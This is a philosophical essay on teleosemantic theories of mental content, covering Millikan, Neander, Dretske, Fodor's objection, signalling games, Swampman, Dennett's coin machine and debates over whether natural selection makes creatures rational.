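The correspondence between a signal and what it means need not hold most of the time. Even if nine in ten of a beaver's tail slaps were false alarms, a slap could still mean danger, as long as beavers dive today because diving after the real alarms helped their ancestors survive. Signals can also form a system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* give the rule for the honeybee's waggle dance, which directs other bees to nectar. A dance at $x$ degrees from the vertical corresponds to nectar $x$ degrees from the direction of the sun. The length of the run, $y$, corresponds to a distance of $k \times y$, where $k$ is a constant that researchers have to measure. Under this rule, even a dance that no bee has performed before has a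 content.

One difficulty for Millikan is that ancestral frogs needed oxygen and gravity, for instance, as well as food, and the signal surely isn't about those. Her interpreters reply that the content includes only conditions that are specific to the signal, and there is just as much oxygen when the frog isn't signalling. A harder case is a fly that carries a disease, or one with a hungry crow standing next to it. Such flies did ancestral frogs no good, so Neander objected that Millikan's theory makes the content something like *food that is not infected, with no crow nearby*. Millikan answered that the frog's eye picks up nothing that carries information about infections or crows. But this may not be enough, because if most flies are healthy, a small, dark, moving thing is a sign of healthy food as well as of food.

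Neander's own theory instead bases a state's content on what selection favoured its producer for responding to. In her sense, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something else. Small, dark, moving things caused ancestral frogs' visual systems to enter the state that set off a snap, and selection favoured the systems in which this happened. Selection could not have favoured visual sensitivity to nutrition, because no frog ever had it. So the state's content is *there is something small, dark and moving*, and a frog that swallows a pellet has seen it correctly.

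Light from the fly and the image on the retina also cause the state, but Neander excludes them with a further condition. Selection favoured responding to the light because this was a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. Her theory still allows for mistakes. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own limbs, which are neither small nor fly-like. Neander also argues that her theory gives the contents vision scientists need to explain how an animal works out what an object is from its visible features. Recordings from toads provide evidence about which features those are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Ganson that some visual cues to distance are only statistically related to it. If distance plays no part in causing the state, her theory can't easily make the state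 about distance.

The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented an imaginary species in 1992, the kimu, that illustrates how Millikan's and Neander's theories differ. Kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause and that they enjoy. Every morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise or some red flowers. At dawn, predators called snorf hunt in the valley, so the climbers survive, and selection favours the mutation for this reason alone. On Millikan's theory the state means something like *fewer snorf this way*, while on Neander's it means *red*. Pietroski points out that if you plant a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu with the mutation will eagerly run to join them. These kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one.

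Millikan accepts the result. She says a state can represent a property other than the one that causes it. Otherwise a tortoise could never think there was food ahead, because it can't see that something is nutritious. Carolyn Price adds that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than looking at something red. But looking at something can be reason enough, as it is for people who get up early to watch sunrises. The content "red" also predicts what the kimu will do about the flag, which "fewer snorf" doesn't. Millikan's content better explains why hill-climbing kimu exist today, but that is a different question from what they will do.

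### Learning to indicate

Fred Dretske began with information. For him, a state *indicates* a condition only if the condition holds and has a probability of one, given the state and suitable background circumstances. Indication can't be mistaken, because nothing indicates a fly if there is no fly. To allow for error, Dretske proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. A fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel is left, but it can fail to do so.

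Dretske saw a problem with this in certain marine bacteria that oxygen kills. Tiny magnets inside them pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone who holds a bar magnet above them can draw them up to their deaths. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they have done perfectly. Selection favoured magnets that indicated where there was no oxygen by indicating the direction of the field, and Dretske concluded that this was not a clear case of error.

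He thought learning could make the difference. Suppose a blackbird learns to recognise a cat by its outline, then by the bell on its collar, and then by the alarm calls of other birds, and all these signs come to cause the same state in the bird. If there is no limit to the signs it could learn, no fixed list of sights and sounds gives the content of that state. The signs have the cat in common. On this account, a state represents what learning recruited it to indicate. If learning can confer functions, perhaps training a neural network can too.

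Dretske's 1986 version gives no definite answer for a frog that snaps by instinct and has only one way of detecting flies. This is a problem because much of perception seems to be innate, and we usually think it is about something in particular. The account also has trouble with animals that learn. Barry Loewer pointed out that an animal stops learning when it dies, so the list of signs is finite after all. And because indication requires a probability of one, a state can't be recruited for indicating flies if pellets also set it off during the learning period. Fodor doubted that real learning often meets this condition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

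Manolo Martínez and Marc Artiga defend the content *fly*, which most people would probably choose. Martínez notes that small, dark, moving things in a frog's surroundings tend to be nutritious. This is because they are flies, whose shared biology gives them all these properties. He holds that the frog's state represents the kind that explains why the properties occur together. Nicholas Agar instead included every property that played a part in the selection, which gives *small, dark, moving frog food*.

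The candidates differ over which snaps are mistakes:

| What the frog snaps at | *Food* (Millikan) | *Small, dark, moving thing* (Neander) | *Fly* (Martínez) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | correct | correct | correct |
| A small, dark beetle that is good to eat | correct | correct | mistaken |
| A lead pellet | mistaken | correct | mistaken |
| An experimenter's hand | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

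All three theories allow for error, so that requirement can't decide between them. Each also derives a single content from the frog's history, as the constitutive claim requires, but only by using a rule about which part of the history matters, and the history itself doesn't supply that rule. Some defenders accept this indeterminacy. Bergman (2021), for instance, compares it to ordinary vagueness, such as how few hairs make a man bald, and thinks there is good reason not to expect it in human beliefs.

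### Fodor's objection

Fodor thought the trouble was more serious. Suppose the flies in some pond are all small, dark and moving, and nothing else there is. The frogs that snap at flies are then the same frogs that snap at dark specks, with the same meals and the same number of descendants. It therefore seems that selection could not have favoured snapping at flies over snapping at specks.

In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor describes this as the difference between selecting and *selecting for*. If all the red marbles in a bag are heavy, anyone who selects the red ones also selects heavy ones, but it doesn't follow that they were selecting for weight. To say what they were selecting for, we have to know what they would have done if some marbles had only one of the two properties. For frogs, we would have to know what would have happened in a pond where most of the specks were airgun pellets.

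When two properties occur together, a breeder's intentions can settle which one was selected for. In Fodor's example, Granny breeds zinnias to sell at the market, and the ones that fetch the best prices also have the most elaborate roots. She is selecting for price, because she wants money. Natural selection has no intentions, so Fodor considers whether laws of nature could settle the question instead, such as a law that fly-snappers always do better than speck-snappers. He doubts that such laws exist, since whether a trait helps depends on everything else about the creature and its surroundings. Being green is useful against a green background, unless it also stops you from finding a mate. No particular size is always best either, since there are plenty of both large and small animals. He concludes that without intentions or laws, nothing makes it true that selection was for one property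 rather than the other.

The usual reply, from the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober, is that selection is for a property if that property helped to cause the selection. Hearts both pump and thump, but they were selected for pumping because only pumping helped keep animals alive. Sober's example is a container of objects with a filter whose holes are all round. If all the round objects happen to be red, only red ones will get through, but the device sorts by shape, not by colour. Fodor agrees that it sorts by shape, but he attributes this to the structure of the mechanism, not to a law of selection.

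This seems to concede what Sober needs. A frog's gut is also a mechanism, and it would extract nourishment from flies and not from lead whatever colour the flies were. We don't need a law about the fitness of fly-snappers to know that frogs in a pond full of lead pellets would starve. Fodor adds that natural selection involves competition and Sober's machine doesn't. But competition determines which frogs leave more descendants, and we can still find out what kept the successful frogs fed by looking at how frogs digest things.

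The causal reply works less well where several properties all made a difference. Neander's example is a change in the haemoglobin of some antelopes. It increased the oxygen in their blood, which let them move to higher ground. The grass there was better, so they became healthier and better at escaping from predators. The change was selected for all of these effects. Likewise, ancestral frogs got fed by responding to things that were small, dark and moving, and those things also had to be nutritious. Both properties helped the frogs get fed, whereas the thumping of a heart is a mere by-product. The causal reply can exclude some descriptions of the frog's state, but choosing between *food* and *small, dark, moving thing* requires one of the further rules that Millikan and Neander propose.

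In 1996, Fodor argued that thoughts can differ in finer ways than histories of selection can. We can think of a figure as having three sides without thinking of it as having three angles, though every triangle has both. Defenders of teleosemantics answer that having three sides and having three angles may be a single property, which the mind represents in two ways. They can then say that the two thoughts differ in their vehicles, or in the simpler ideas that make them up, but not in what they are about. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin raise the broader objection that teleosemantics explains only a poorer kind of relation between cognitive states and the world than content. In *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content* (2022), Mann and Pain say this objection depends on requiring a theory of content to explain both how states can be true or false and how they can distinguish between descriptions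 that fit the same things.

Fodor also suspects that the explanation is circular. If a state has its content because selection favoured it, we can't then say that selection favoured it because of its content. A defender of teleosemantics can give up the second claim. In the first frogs to snap, selection favoured a causal arrangement that got them fed, and on this view there was no content until the arrangement had a record of success.

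### A signal that selection creates

A simple game illustrates how this could happen. Suppose beavers are in danger half the time and safe the other half. One beaver can see whether there is danger, and slaps the water either once or twice. Another can only hear the slaps, and either dives or keeps feeding. Both benefit if the listener dives when there is danger or feeds when there is none, and otherwise neither does.

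The beaver that slaps could follow any of four rules: one slap for danger and two for safety, the reverse, always one slap, or always two. The listener also has four possible rules. Of the 16 pairs of rules, 12 succeed half the time, because the slaps never vary or the listener ignores them. Two pairs always fail, because the listener responds to each signal as if it were the other. The remaining two always succeed, one with a single slap for danger and the other with a double slap.

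Now suppose that every beaver inherits one of the two successful pairs and takes turns at slapping and listening. Let $x$ be the proportion that use a single slap for danger. These beavers succeed only with their own kind, so their average payoff is $x$, and the average payoff of the others is $1-x$. If each kind reproduces in proportion to its payoff, the proportion in the next generation is

$$x' = \frac{x^2}{x^2 + (1-x)^2}$$

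It starts at 0.6, rises successively to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96, and is above 0.99 after four generations. If it had started at 0.4, a double slap would have become the signal for danger.

Once everyone uses the same rules, hearing a single slap raises the probability of danger from 1/2 to 1. In bits, the information that the slap carries about danger is

$$\log_2 \frac{P(\text{danger} \mid \text{one slap})}{P(\text{danger})} = \log_2 \frac{1}{1/2} = 1$$

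In the mixed population at the start, a single slap from a random beaver raised the probability of danger only to 0.6, about a quarter of a bit of information. Selection has increased that information and has also provided a standard of error, which a measure of information does not provide by itself. If a beaver now slaps once when all is safe, the slap is an error because it does not correspond to the condition that explains why beavers respond to single slaps as they do.

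However, the slap is linked as closely to the listener's behaviour as it is to the danger. A slap also raises the probability of a dive from 1/2 to 1, so it carries one bit about the dive as well. We can read the slap as a report, *there is danger*, or as a command, *dive*. Both readings fit every round of the game, and selection favoured the whole sequence from danger to slap to dive. Millikan calls a signal that both describes and directs a *pushmi-pullyu* representation, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The CGRP neurons raise the same problem, since their activity could mean *danger* or *stop what you are doing*.

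A richer game might distinguish a report from an order. If beavers with young responded to a single slap by fetching them, while the others dived, the slap would correspond to one situation but two different actions, so it would be simpler to interpret it as a report. A belief usually differs from an order in the same way, since what you do when you believe it's raining depends on what else you believe and want.

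Brains may not contain senders and receivers at all. A cell in the middle of a vertebrate brain receives signals from many cells and sends signals to many others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rosa Cao and Peter Godfrey-Smith have both questioned whether the sender-receiver model suits such complex systems. Nicholas Shea's 2018 version of teleosemantics does not use the model. He requires that a system produce some outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions, and that selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival have stabilised this. The system must also produce the outcome through inner states that stand in useful relations to the world, such as carrying information about it. These states can then have content without one part of the brain sending messages to another.

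### Swampman

All of these theories rely on a creature's past, but Swampman, an accidental duplicate of a human being (Davidson himself, in the original story), has none. On standard versions of teleosemantics, none of his brain states are true or false, or accurate or inaccurate. He would have no thoughts about anything, even though he could take Davidson's place without Davidson's closest friends noticing.

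Many people find this incredible. Davidson raised the case as a possible objection to his own theory of content, which depended on history but not on functions. Everyone agrees that Swampman can't remember Davidson's wedding, because he wasn't there, and that he is wrong if he takes Davidson's house to be his own. The objection is that he can surely at least see the tree in front of him.

One response is that our intuitions about Swampman come from a habit that misleads us here. Almost everything we meet that is as intricate as an eye is the product of selection or design, so we assume that Swampman's eyes are for seeing. Dretske imagined a storm in a junkyard that assembles a replica of his old car by chance, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of fuel. Nobody made the gauge to measure fuel, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though we are tempted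 to call it broken.

This is easier to accept about a gauge than about a mind. If Swampman is conscious, some things presumably look red to him, and that experience already seems to have content. Dretske was prepared to deny that Swampman would have such experiences. Neander and Papineau suggest instead that he could be conscious without his states having genuine content. Neither response makes the original result much less strange.

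Millikan and Neander also argue that the intuition is irrelevant. People in 1700 would have called any clear, drinkable liquid that fell as rain "water". They would have been wrong about any that wasn't H₂O, because a liquid is water if it has the right chemical structure, however it strikes us. Similarly, what makes something a thought may turn out to be its history. This is a reasonable answer to an argument that relies on intuition alone, but it means the case for teleosemantics has to rest on how well it accounts for real creatures such as frogs, and its defenders disagree about frogs.

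Other philosophers change the theory so that Swampman can think. If contributions to a creature's own survival can give its states functions, as Shea allows, then Swampman will start to have thoughts once his brain has kept him alive for a while. His first sight of a tree would be about nothing, but an identical state later might be about a tree. On Bence Nanay's view, functions don't depend on the past. Roughly, a trait's function is to do whatever *would* contribute to the organism's fitness if the trait did it. Swampman's eyes then have functions from the start, and his perceptions can have content. But on such a view selection no longer gives a state its content, and the tame mouse's cells would be judged by what helps the mouse now.

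### A coin machine in Panama

Dennett agreed that functions depend on history, but he denied that history always settles what a state means. He described an American drinks machine that enters a state he called Q when it accepts a quarter or, sometimes, a worthless metal disc. Accepting a disc is a mistake only because the people who built and own the machine want quarters.

Then somebody ships the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and the machine can't tell the two coins apart. Nothing inside it has changed, but its new owners want balboas, so it is now correct when it accepts a quarter-balboa and mistaken when it accepts a US quarter.

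The first quarter-balboa the machine accepts could count as a correct detection or as a mistake left over from its ten years in America. Dennett held that this depends on how the machine got to Panama. If the owner of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to accept quarter-balboas, accepting them is already its function. If it arrived by accident, the first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean something once somebody sees that the machine is useful and adopts it. Where the machine's history supports more than one description, we can choose which to use.

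Few philosophers would object to this account of a drinks machine, but Dennett also applied it to people. He imagined someone who wants to be alive in the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to look after their sleeping body until then. The robot has to find energy, avoid danger and make its own plans. Dennett argued that if the robot's states have meaning only because of the purpose somebody built it for, then the same is true of ours, because natural selection built us to preserve our genes. *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines* (Nanay, 2006) quotes him as saying that genes "are the Unmeant Meaners, and not us".

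We can ask an engineer what a part is for, but natural selection has no intentions to ask about. Dennett concluded that when the evidence supports several accounts of what a state is for, no deeper fact makes one of them correct. On this view, a biologist would still be wrong to say that the frog's state means *heron*. But if *food* and *fly* explain the frog's behaviour and history equally well, there is no answer to which one the state really means. This is a much weaker version of the constitutive claim than Millikan or Neander want, and it is close to the view that contents are useful labels that have to fit certain facts.

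Nanay objects that natural selection is not related to us as a programmer is to a computer. A programmer's design is enough to explain why a computer has its function, but it is controversial whether selection even helps to explain why a particular creature has its traits. Sober held that selection only removes things. Suppose a useful mutation arises in one of two siblings, and the other dies young. The survivor's daughter inherits the trait. She has it because the mutation arose and she inherited it, and her uncle's death made no difference. Neander replied that selection over many generations does help to explain such traits. Nanay does not claim to settle the dispute, but points out that Dennett's argument assumes one side of it.

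Nanay's other objection also applies to Neander's definition of a proper function. Selection acted on your ancestors' hearts, not on yours. Your heart gets its function from theirs only if it belongs to the same type, and Nanay asks what makes them the same type. If the answer is that they all have the function of pumping blood, the explanation is circular. Shape can't define the type, because a fish's heart has a different structure from a crocodile's, and a malformed heart is still a heart. Descent can't define it either, because an eagle's wing descends from the foreleg of an ancient amphibian but is not a foreleg.

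Counting only recent ancestors doesn't help, because an eagle's eyes seem to be of the same type as that amphibian's eyes. Nanay thinks the only relevant difference is that selection began to favour forelimbs for something new but kept favouring eyes for the same thing. Using this difference to define the type brings function back into the definition.

Neander and Alexander Rosenberg answered a similar charge in 2012, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. They begin with a line of descent, which biologists can trace through inheritance without knowing what anything is for. They divide the line at the points where selection for a given effect starts and stops. In the eagle's case, one division falls where selection for flight began. This history determines both the type and the function, so neither has to be identified before the other. This seems to remove the circularity,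 though it does not restore Dennett's comparison with a programmer. The method would also be very hard to apply to the CGRP neurons, because researchers would have to find out what such cells did for ancestral mice, and brain cells rarely fossilize.

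## Whether natural selection makes creatures rational

Nobody can study the brain cells of ancestral mice, but perhaps we can work out what a mouse's states are about without doing so. If natural selection makes creatures rational, we only have to ask what a mouse in a given situation ought to believe and want. Dennett's visitor to a distant planet planned to interpret the creatures there in this way. The visitor knew nothing about their history except that they had evolved, and took that as a reason to expect sensible beliefs.

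*Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich 1985) reconstructs the argument behind this expectation from hints in Dennett's work. The first premise is that selection favours ways of forming beliefs that mostly produce true ones, because true beliefs generally help a creature cope with its surroundings. The second is that such ways of forming beliefs are rational. The conclusion is that selection favours rational ways of forming beliefs. Stich thinks both premises are false.

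### Useful mistakes and reliable habits

Stich challenges the first premise by describing experiments in which John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode, the rats avoided that flavour. Other laboratories got the same result when up to 12 hours passed between the meal and the radiation. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage they had eaten in, or pellets of a distinctive size. If they had eaten two foods before they fell ill, which one they later avoided depended much more on which was unfamiliar than on which they had eaten last.

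These rats behave as if they believe that anything with that taste will make them very ill. In the laboratory this is false, because the radiation made them ill. Stich suspects that it is mostly false in the wild as well, since rats probably catch many of their illnesses from viruses and bacteria that do not come from food. He had no figures, but he doesn't need them, because no biologist would be puzzled if he turned out to be right. A rat that avoids several harmless foods may lose less than a rat that eats one poison.

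Someone could object that the rats have acquired a distaste, which can't be true or false. Stich replies that selection could produce mostly false beliefs in the same way that it produces aversions to foods that are in most cases harmless.

Against the second premise, Stich describes a toad that needs only one bad experience to learn to avoid a noxious kind of millipede. If someone rolls airgun pellets past it, though, it will keep swallowing them until it is stuffed with them. The toad's way of choosing food works well in its normal habitat, but Stich doubts that it is the right way to deal with pellets. He sympathises with readers who don't know what would count as rational for a toad, so he also gives a human example. People tend to expect causes to resemble their effects, and so to think that great events must have great causes. This may have served hunter-gatherers well, but it is a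 poor guide to the causes of cancer.

The objection about unfamiliar surroundings is a particular problem for neuroscience. A mouse on a ring-shaped track with a robot behind it is about as far from the conditions its ancestors lived in as the toad is. Even if selection made mice rational in the fields where they evolved, we could not assume they are rational in the laboratory, where researchers record from their brains.

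### The cost of missing a predator

We can put numbers on the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. Suppose that running when there is no predator costs a mouse 1 unit, in energy and lost feeding time, and that failing to run from a predator costs it 20. Getting it right costs nothing. If $p$ is the chance that a predator is there, running costs $1-p$ on average and staying costs $20p$. The mouse does better to run whenever

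$$1-p < 20p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\%$$

Now suppose that one rustle in ten comes from a predator. Over a hundred rustles, a mouse that always runs makes 90 needless dashes, for a total loss of 90. A mouse that never runs meets ten predators, for a loss of 200. The best policy is to run every time, even though nine out of ten runs will be false alarms.

Some state in the mouse's brain connects the rustle with the running. If its content is *predator*, the state is false nine times in ten, and selection has favoured a mouse that is usually mistaken. If its content is *there may be a predator*, the state is true every time, and selection has favoured a mouse that judges its situation correctly and is sensibly cautious. The mouse runs on the same occasions and survives equally well either way, so we can't work out which content is right from the fact that its policy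 is optimal.

Someone who assumes that evolved creatures have mostly true beliefs will choose *there may be a predator*. We could likewise say that Garcia's rats believe only that the food *might* make them ill. This makes Stich's example less decisive than it seems, because he also had to choose a content for the rats' state before he could call it false. But it doesn't show that selection leads to true beliefs. If we always choose a content that makes the belief true, we can't count the truth of the creature's beliefs as a discovery about selection.

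On Millikan's theory, a state can have the content *predator* even if there is usually no predator when it occurs, just as a beaver's slap can mean danger even if most slaps are false alarms. Anyone who accepts her account of how selection gives states their content should therefore not expect selection to make those states mostly true.

It doesn't help to assume that the mouse weighs how likely a predator is against how bad each mistake would be. Imagine a second mouse that exaggerates the odds of a predator tenfold but minds being caught only a tenth as much. After the rustle, the true odds are 1 to 9, but this mouse takes them to be 10 to 9. It considers being caught only twice as bad as running for nothing, so it runs whenever it puts the chance of a predator above 1/3. That happens when the true chance is above 1/21, which is also when the first mouse runs, so the two mice always run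 on the same occasions. After the rustle, the first thinks that there is probably no predator but that it would be terrible to be wrong, while the second thinks that there probably is one but is less worried about it.

A similar problem arises for anatomy. Dennett (1990), in *The Interpretation of Texts, People and Other Artifacts*, quotes the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg on biologists who object to saying what each structure in a body is for. Selection acts on the whole organism, so we can often assign one part a different function, adjust what we say about the other parts to compensate, and end up with an organism just as fit, just as the lower cost compensates for the exaggerated odds in the second mouse.

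An experimenter might be able to tell the mice apart by giving them a choice in which both mistakes are equally bad for the mouse. Suppose a mouse gets a seed for going left if a predator made the rustle and for going right if something else did. The first mouse should go right and the second should go left. The test works only if the state that makes the mouse run also guides its choice of direction, and we would have to look inside the mouse to check that.

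### Gould, Lewontin and the bluebirds

So far we have assumed that the mouse's policy is the best one available. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) argued that other biologists were much too ready to make this kind of assumption. They named the habit after Dr Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks that noses were made to carry spectacles.

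St Mark's in Venice has a dome that rests on rounded arches. Between the arches are tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, and each contains a mosaic of an evangelist above a man pouring water. Anyone who mounts a dome on arches like these will get spandrels, and the artists made good use of them. The figures fit so well that a visitor might think the architect created the spaces to hold them. Gould and Lewontin thought many features of animals were by-products of this kind. The ancestors of *Tyrannosaurus* had longer front legs, which may have shrunk as a side effect of the growth of the head and hind legs. *Tyrannosaurus* may still have used its tiny front legs to help it get up, as a museum suggested on a label.

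They also objected to dividing an animal into "traits" and giving each a purpose. The human chin, for example, results from the interaction of two areas of growth in the jaw, though it looks like a single trait. Neuroscientists who divide a brain into circuits and ask what each is for risk the same mistake. An animal's ancestry and development also limit the forms that selection can produce, so even a feature that selection has shaped may be far from the best imaginable.

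Gould and Lewontin's most serious complaint was about testing. In one study they criticised, David Barash put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away. He did this once before the females laid their eggs and twice afterwards, ten days apart. The returning males were aggressive towards the dummy and their mates the first time, but much less so later. Barash explained the change by saying that a rival threatens a male's paternity only before there are eggs. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that a male might have recognised the dummy. Barash could have checked this by showing a male the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid.

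Which explanation we accept affects what we should say is in the bluebird's mind. If Barash was right, something in the male's brain might represent a rival who could father the chicks, but under the alternative it might represent a harmless thing he has seen before. Explaining the behaviour as good design can't support the first content unless somebody has ruled out the second.

Other researchers repeated the experiment with eastern bluebirds and added a female dummy. The males never attacked their mates, but the females attacked the female dummy. The researchers suggested that possessiveness would be too risky for males of this species because replacement mates are scarce, and said that both studies agreed with evolutionary theory. Gould and Lewontin asked what use a theory was if no careful study could count against it.

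### Dennett's defence of assuming good design

Dennett (1983), in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*, proposed that people who study animals in the wild should adopt the intentional stance, and illustrated the method with the calls of vervet monkeys. He accepted that this allied him with the biologists whom Gould and Lewontin were attacking. Those biologists assume that an animal's body is well designed, and Dennett made the same assumption about its beliefs and desires. He thought Gould and Lewontin's criticisms identified real dangers in careless work but were no reason to give up either assumption, and he compared the criticisms with Skinner's arguments against explaining behaviour by what goes on in the mind.

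In his 1990 paper, Dennett explains how the assumption is supposed to work. A biologist who wants to know why some birds lay four eggs begins by supposing that four is better than three or five. She then asks what would have to be true for four to be better, and makes predictions by calculating food, energy and the chicks' chances of survival. She learns rather little if the predictions are correct, but if one is wrong, she looks for something she left out rather than concluding that the bird is badly designed.

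Gould and Lewontin had already complained about people who replace each failed adaptive story with another. Whether this is reasonable seems to depend on whether the biologist tests the new story. The suggestion about scarce mates is respectable if somebody counts the unmated females and compares places where they are common with places where they are rare. Otherwise it is merely a way of avoiding defeat. *Adaptationalist imperatives and panglossian paradigms* (1985) contains a stronger defence, that the supposed defects are essential to research under any "extremal" theory, meaning one that describes some quantity as being at a maximum or minimum. If a ray of light seems to take a slow route, a physicist will look for an overlooked lens before giving up the law of least time. But physicists had plenty of independent evidence for that law, and it is doubtful that biologists have as much for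 the claim that animals are optimal.

The biologist John Maynard Smith, who made great use of optimality models, argued in 1978 that a test of such a model checks particular assumptions about the animal's goal and the constraints on it, not whether nature optimises. *Adaptation and satisficing* (Maynard Smith, 1983), a commentary on Dennett's paper, uses Herbert Simon's term "satisficing" for accepting the first option that is good enough. A satisficing bird might stay in a bush as long as it was finding ten berries a minute, even if there was a better bush nearby. Competition will eliminate such birds only if a bird with a better rule turns up.

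In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett conceded that selection can only filter the variants that arise, and he agreed with Lewontin that no principle ensures that it will lead to the best one. For example, he thought optimality could not predict whether snails will evolve a defence against a parasite that castrates them. If they don't, he thought, the parasite may wipe out its hosts and so itself, or the two may go on as they are.

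Millikan also wrote a commentary on the 1983 paper. Her theory of content is compatible with Dennett's concession, because it doesn't require evolved creatures to be optimal or rational. The concession is a bigger problem for the visitor on the distant planet, who was using selection to work out what the creatures ought to believe.

The policy of looking for good design might still be worth following. Godfrey-Smith, in *Three kinds of adaptationism*, calls this methodological adaptationism and describes it as advice to biologists rather than a claim about what selection has done. The policy can lead a researcher to propose that certain cells signal danger, and it can suggest an experiment, but it doesn't add to the evidence that the proposal is true.

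### The hard line and the soft line

Human error is a more direct problem for the assumption of rationality. An ideally rational creature would believe everything that follows from its beliefs and would never contradict itself. People aren't like this. When psychologists gave 128 university students a short logic puzzle about cards, for example, only five solved it. Stich reads Dennett as dealing with such failures in two ways, which Stich calls the hard line and the soft line.

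On the hard line, we keep the ideal and play down the exceptions. If someone's behaviour doesn't make sense, we first look for a belief or desire that would make it reasonable. If we can't find one, we stop talking about beliefs and explain the behaviour by how the person's brain is built or programmed. Stich thinks we don't do this. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, Stich supposes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, rather than that the boy is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents.

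We also make allowances for mistakes when we decide whom to blame. Stich imagines an engineer named Oscar whose job is to stop any operation that might cause an explosion. After an explosion, an inquiry finds that Oscar's data entailed an equation that any safety engineer would recognise as a warning. But to derive it, he would have needed a theorem that a professor proved six months later. An ideally rational engineer would have believed the equation, but we don't think Oscar did, and we excuse him. His colleague Otto has to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. Otto sees the light, remembers the instruction and does nothing, and says that evacuating never occurred to him. We find this hard to accept and suspect a hidden motive. Stich thinks we react differently because we can imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's.

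A defender of the hard line could define "rational" as whatever selection favours. Evolved creatures would then be rational by definition, at least when nothing had gone wrong with them. But we could no longer use logic or decision theory to work out what they should believe, since selection sometimes favours habits that violate both. We would need to know about their bodies, surroundings and history, but the intentional stance was supposed to be useful when we don't know such things.

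On the soft line, we start with the ideal and then weaken it to fit a particular person or species. We might describe a system that reasons well but has a poor memory, or one that draws only short chains of inferences. Dennett himself had doubts about this, saying that fixing a permissible level of error would be like adding a rule to chess that allowed up to $k$ illegal moves per game.

Stich likes the soft line better but rejects it because it still treats beliefs as devices for prediction, which he thinks doesn't fit with how we regard people as responsible for what they do. Dennett had allowed that we would be shocked to discover that some people were puppets controlled by Martians. Stich replies that we could still predict the puppets' behaviour from the intentional stance, so it is hard to see why Dennett should be shocked.

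His second reason applies more widely. He doubts we know what it means to say a creature *ought* to have a certain belief. Should Descartes have believed his own theory that the planets move in vortices? Should a frog believe that there is an insect to its right, or only that there is food there, or that if it flicks out its tongue something tasty will end up in its mouth? If the insect is the kind that gives frogs indigestion, should the frog believe that too? If these questions have no clear answers, a visitor can't work out what a creature believes by first working out what it ought to believe.

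Dennett replied to Stich in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981). He said he used "rational" as a general word of approval for ways of thinking, not to mean perfectly logical or favoured by selection, and he was prepared to change his mind about which ways deserved it. He also returned to the lemonade stand. When we point out the mistake, we expect the boy to be surprised and embarrassed and to hand over the two cents, because we take him to be reasonable. But if we try to say exactly which false belief led to the mistake, we may find that no answer is better than the others.

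This seems right about the boy's behaviour after the mistake, and perhaps about the difficulty of finding the exact belief. But "he is bad at subtraction" is still a useful explanation, and it lets us predict that he will do better if he charges ten cents a glass. Dennett's broad definition also makes the assumption of rationality much less informative. If a creature is rational as long as it thinks in ways we would approve of on reflection, we need to know a lot about how it thinks before we can say whether it is rational, and we can't learn that just from the fact that it evolved.

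### Attributing content without assuming rationality

Stich suggests that we compare people with ourselves, not with an ideal. When I say that you believe it's raining, I mean that you are in a state similar to the one that would lead me to say sincerely "It's raining". The similarity is a matter of degree and depends partly on the state's typical causes and effects, including the conclusions it leads to. This explains why we have trouble with Otto's mistake but not with Oscar's. On this account, beliefs are also real inner states, so brain scientists could in principle discover that people don't have any.

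The proposal works less well for mice. If we can describe a creature's beliefs only as far as it resembles us, we should expect to be able to say little about a mouse's beliefs, and even less about a circuit in its brain. Stich might accept this, but people who record from neurons usually hope to say more.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett began from behaviour instead. In his commentary *Cognitive ethology* (1983), he accepted the conclusions of Dennett's paper but thought the paper was likely to do more harm than good. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he explained that Dennett had made attributing thoughts to animals seem like a matter of luck, when it could be done with a good deal of discipline. Bennett's own rule, the *unity condition*, lets us explain what an animal does by its beliefs and desires only if this brings together behaviour that would otherwise have nothing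 in common.

A sea creature might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. We don't need to mention beliefs about food to explain this, because one kind of stimulus always leads to one kind of movement. Another animal might chase, dig and climb in response to many different sights and smells. These occasions may have nothing in common except that the animal could do something to get food, and its movements may share only a tendency to get it. This entitles us to say that the animal wants food and thinks that what it is doing will bring it some. Bennett allows for mistakes by including situations that are relevantly similar, given the animal's senses, to ones in which it really could get food.

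The same rule can help us interpret the monkeys' alarm calls. A monkey that calls might want the others to believe that a leopard is nearby, or it might only want them to climb a tree. Suppose that the others could use the news in several different ways, and that the monkey calls whenever any of these would be useful. Then a desire to make them believe there is a leopard would explain all the calls, while a desire to get them up a tree would explain only some.

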